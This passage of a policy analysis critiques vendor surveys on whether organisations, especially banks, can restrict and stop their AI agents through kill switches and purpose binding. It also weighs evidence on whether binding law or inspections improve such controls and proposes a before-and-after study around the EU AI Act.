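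Its 2026 report is based on a larger and different group of respondents. Two other surveys cover banks. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, published the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which Stephen T cited to the FSB. Grant Thornton, which sells audits and advice, published *Banking insights* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Main finding on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, December 2025 | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in 10 industries and 8 regions | 37% had purpose binding and 40% a kill switch |
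| Kiteworks, second quarter of 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology staff, 92% of them at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | 26% had purpose binding and 30% a formal kill switch |
| Wolters Kluwer, first half of 2026 | 230 US banking professionals, from small banks to very large ones | 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area where their bank was least prepared |
| Grant Thornton, 2026 | Banking executives | 18% were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls |

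All four rely on what people said about their own employers. Nobody checked whether a kill switch worked or whether an organisation without one could have stopped its agent another way.

A smaller share of organisations reported having controls in the second Kiteworks survey than in the first, a few months earlier. Different respondents and differently worded questions are a more likely explanation than a real decline, although the company writes that the gap "widened, not narrowed". The share reporting human review also fell, from 59% to 30%, and it is hard to believe that half the organisations with human reviewers dismissed them in that time.

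The 2026 report is also inconsistent. The share of organisations with a kill switch is 30% in its summary and 21% elsewhere. It reports that 33% forward AI access logs to a central monitoring system but only 29% generate such logs, which Kiteworks acknowledges is impossible. The share able to produce a complete record of an AI system's data access within one business day is 27% in the summary and 50% in a later chart.

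The 70% figure also includes organisations with no AI to stop, since only 64% of the respondents' organisations had deployed any. If every reported kill switch belonged to an organisation that had deployed AI, the share among those organisations would be 30 ÷ 64, or about 47%. About 53% of them would still lack a formal kill switch, but that is much less alarming than 70%.

Kiteworks counts a capability to terminate an agent on demand only if it is formal, meaning documented, so a company whose engineers could simply disable the agent's account might answer no. Other companies might wrongly answer yes, since 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to stop it.

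American Banker's headline about the Wolters Kluwer survey, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, is misleading. It adds the 38% of respondents who chose reporting AI failures as their bank's weakest area to the 34% who chose kill switches. Even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area, so a banker who chose kill switches may work at a bank that has them. Respondents who chose reporting gave no information about kill switches. The survey also counted individuals, so 72% can't be a percentage of banks.

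Independent evidence is scarcer and addresses a different question. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Nannini and colleagues cite, relies on public information and comes from researchers with no product to sell. Of the 13 agents they rated at the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations from their developers that were specific to the agent. The index can help someone choose a vendor, but it can't show whether a deployer later gave the product a shared password.

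The surveys suggest that many large organisations lack a documented and tested way to restrict and stop their agents. They do not support a precise percentage, and they provide almost no information about small companies.

### Whether binding law makes the difference

Kiteworks offers two comparisons that seem to favour binding law. In its 2025 survey, organisations that the EU AI Act did not affect were 22 to 33 percentage points behind the others on every major AI control. Of the unaffected organisations, 72% lacked purpose binding, which implies that 39% to 50% of the others lacked it.

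The Act's duties on high-risk systems were not in force when the respondents answered, so compliance with them can't explain the difference. Some companies may have prepared early. But companies affected by the Act are also more likely to trade internationally and use AI heavily, and Kiteworks found that heavy users had better controls than beginners. European Business Magazine's *Europe's AI Security Controls Lag Global Standards, New Research Finds* reports that, in the same survey, European organisations trailed global benchmarks in detecting AI-specific threats and responding to breaches involving AI. A law might encourage companies to set limits and write assessments before it improves their ability to respond to an attack.

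The other comparison is between industries. For 2026, Kiteworks scored each organisation on 11 security controls and attributed the financial sector's high average to binding rules such as DORA. But manufacturing did just as well:

| Sector | Average score out of 100 | Equivalent number of controls, out of 11 | Approximate number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 43.3 | 4.8 | 73 |
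| Manufacturing | 43.0 | 4.7 | 73 |
| Federal government | 22.7 | 2.5 | 18 |

Binding rules do not appear to be the main cause of good controls. Finance is not well ahead of manufacturing, and government bodies with compulsory security standards are far behind both. Kiteworks also draws conclusions from the even lower score of defence contractors, but only three took part, too few to support any conclusion.

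This is still poor evidence that law makes no difference, because only three of the 11 controls are specific to AI and large manufacturers have legal duties too. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers makers of products such as machinery, vehicles and medical devices. Their customers may also demand controls by contract. A bank and a car maker with the same score could therefore have reached it for different reasons.

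Evidence from outside AI suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than a rule's legal status. Brokers had been required to preserve business messages for decades when the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million in December 2021. The firm admitted that employees, including managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones without keeping the messages. Dozens of other firms later paid penalties for similar failures. The firms had compliance departments and a clear, binding rule, but many of the employees responsible for enforcing it had broken it themselves.

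Lenders may worry less about compliance when regulatory penalties fall. An index of US lenders' concern about managing risk and compliance fell from 117 in 2023 to 99 in 2024 and 88 in 2025, following a significant drop in penalties (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Concern can also fall because a lender's controls have improved. But if fewer penalties lead to less spending on controls, requirements enforced through bank examination will become less binding in the United States. The OCC is also revising its enforcement and supervisory standards, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

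Inspections can change behaviour. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson compare them with similar firms it had not chosen. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, they found that inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Both groups were subject to the same law, so the difference came from the inspections. The same method would work for AI agents, although restricting an agent is more complicated than guarding a machine.

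The AI Act will create a good opportunity for a similar study. From December 2027, its high-risk rules will cover agents that assess people for mortgages, but the Commission's draft guidelines exclude agents that assess companies for loans. Many banks will run both kinds, DORA already applies to both, and the same security staff may manage both. Comparing the two within each bank would therefore remove many of the differences that distort the industry figures.

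Independent testers would visit a sample of banks before and after the rules begin. They would try to revoke each agent's access, look for permissions it does not use, check whether the bank can tell its running copies apart, and ask staff to reconstruct a past decision. Suppose 40% of both kinds of agent passed at first, and that two years later 75% of the mortgage agents and 55% of the company-loan agents did. The estimated effect of the law would be:

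(75 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 20 percentage points

The 15-point rise among company-loan agents would reflect all other changes, such as better products and new guidance. If a bank applied its new controls to both agents for convenience, the calculation would understate the law's effect, so the testers should also ask why the bank made each change. They should start well before December 2027, because the law would otherwise seem ineffective at banks that prepared early.

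Regulators could add a second comparison by telling a random half of the banks to expect an inspection. If the rules alone produced most of the improvement, that would be strong evidence for binding AI law. If only the banks expecting an inspection improved, a new statute would matter less than having enough examiners to enforce banks' existing duties. If the company-loan agents improved as much as the others without the rules or an expected inspection, that would support the view that companies mainly need good guidance.
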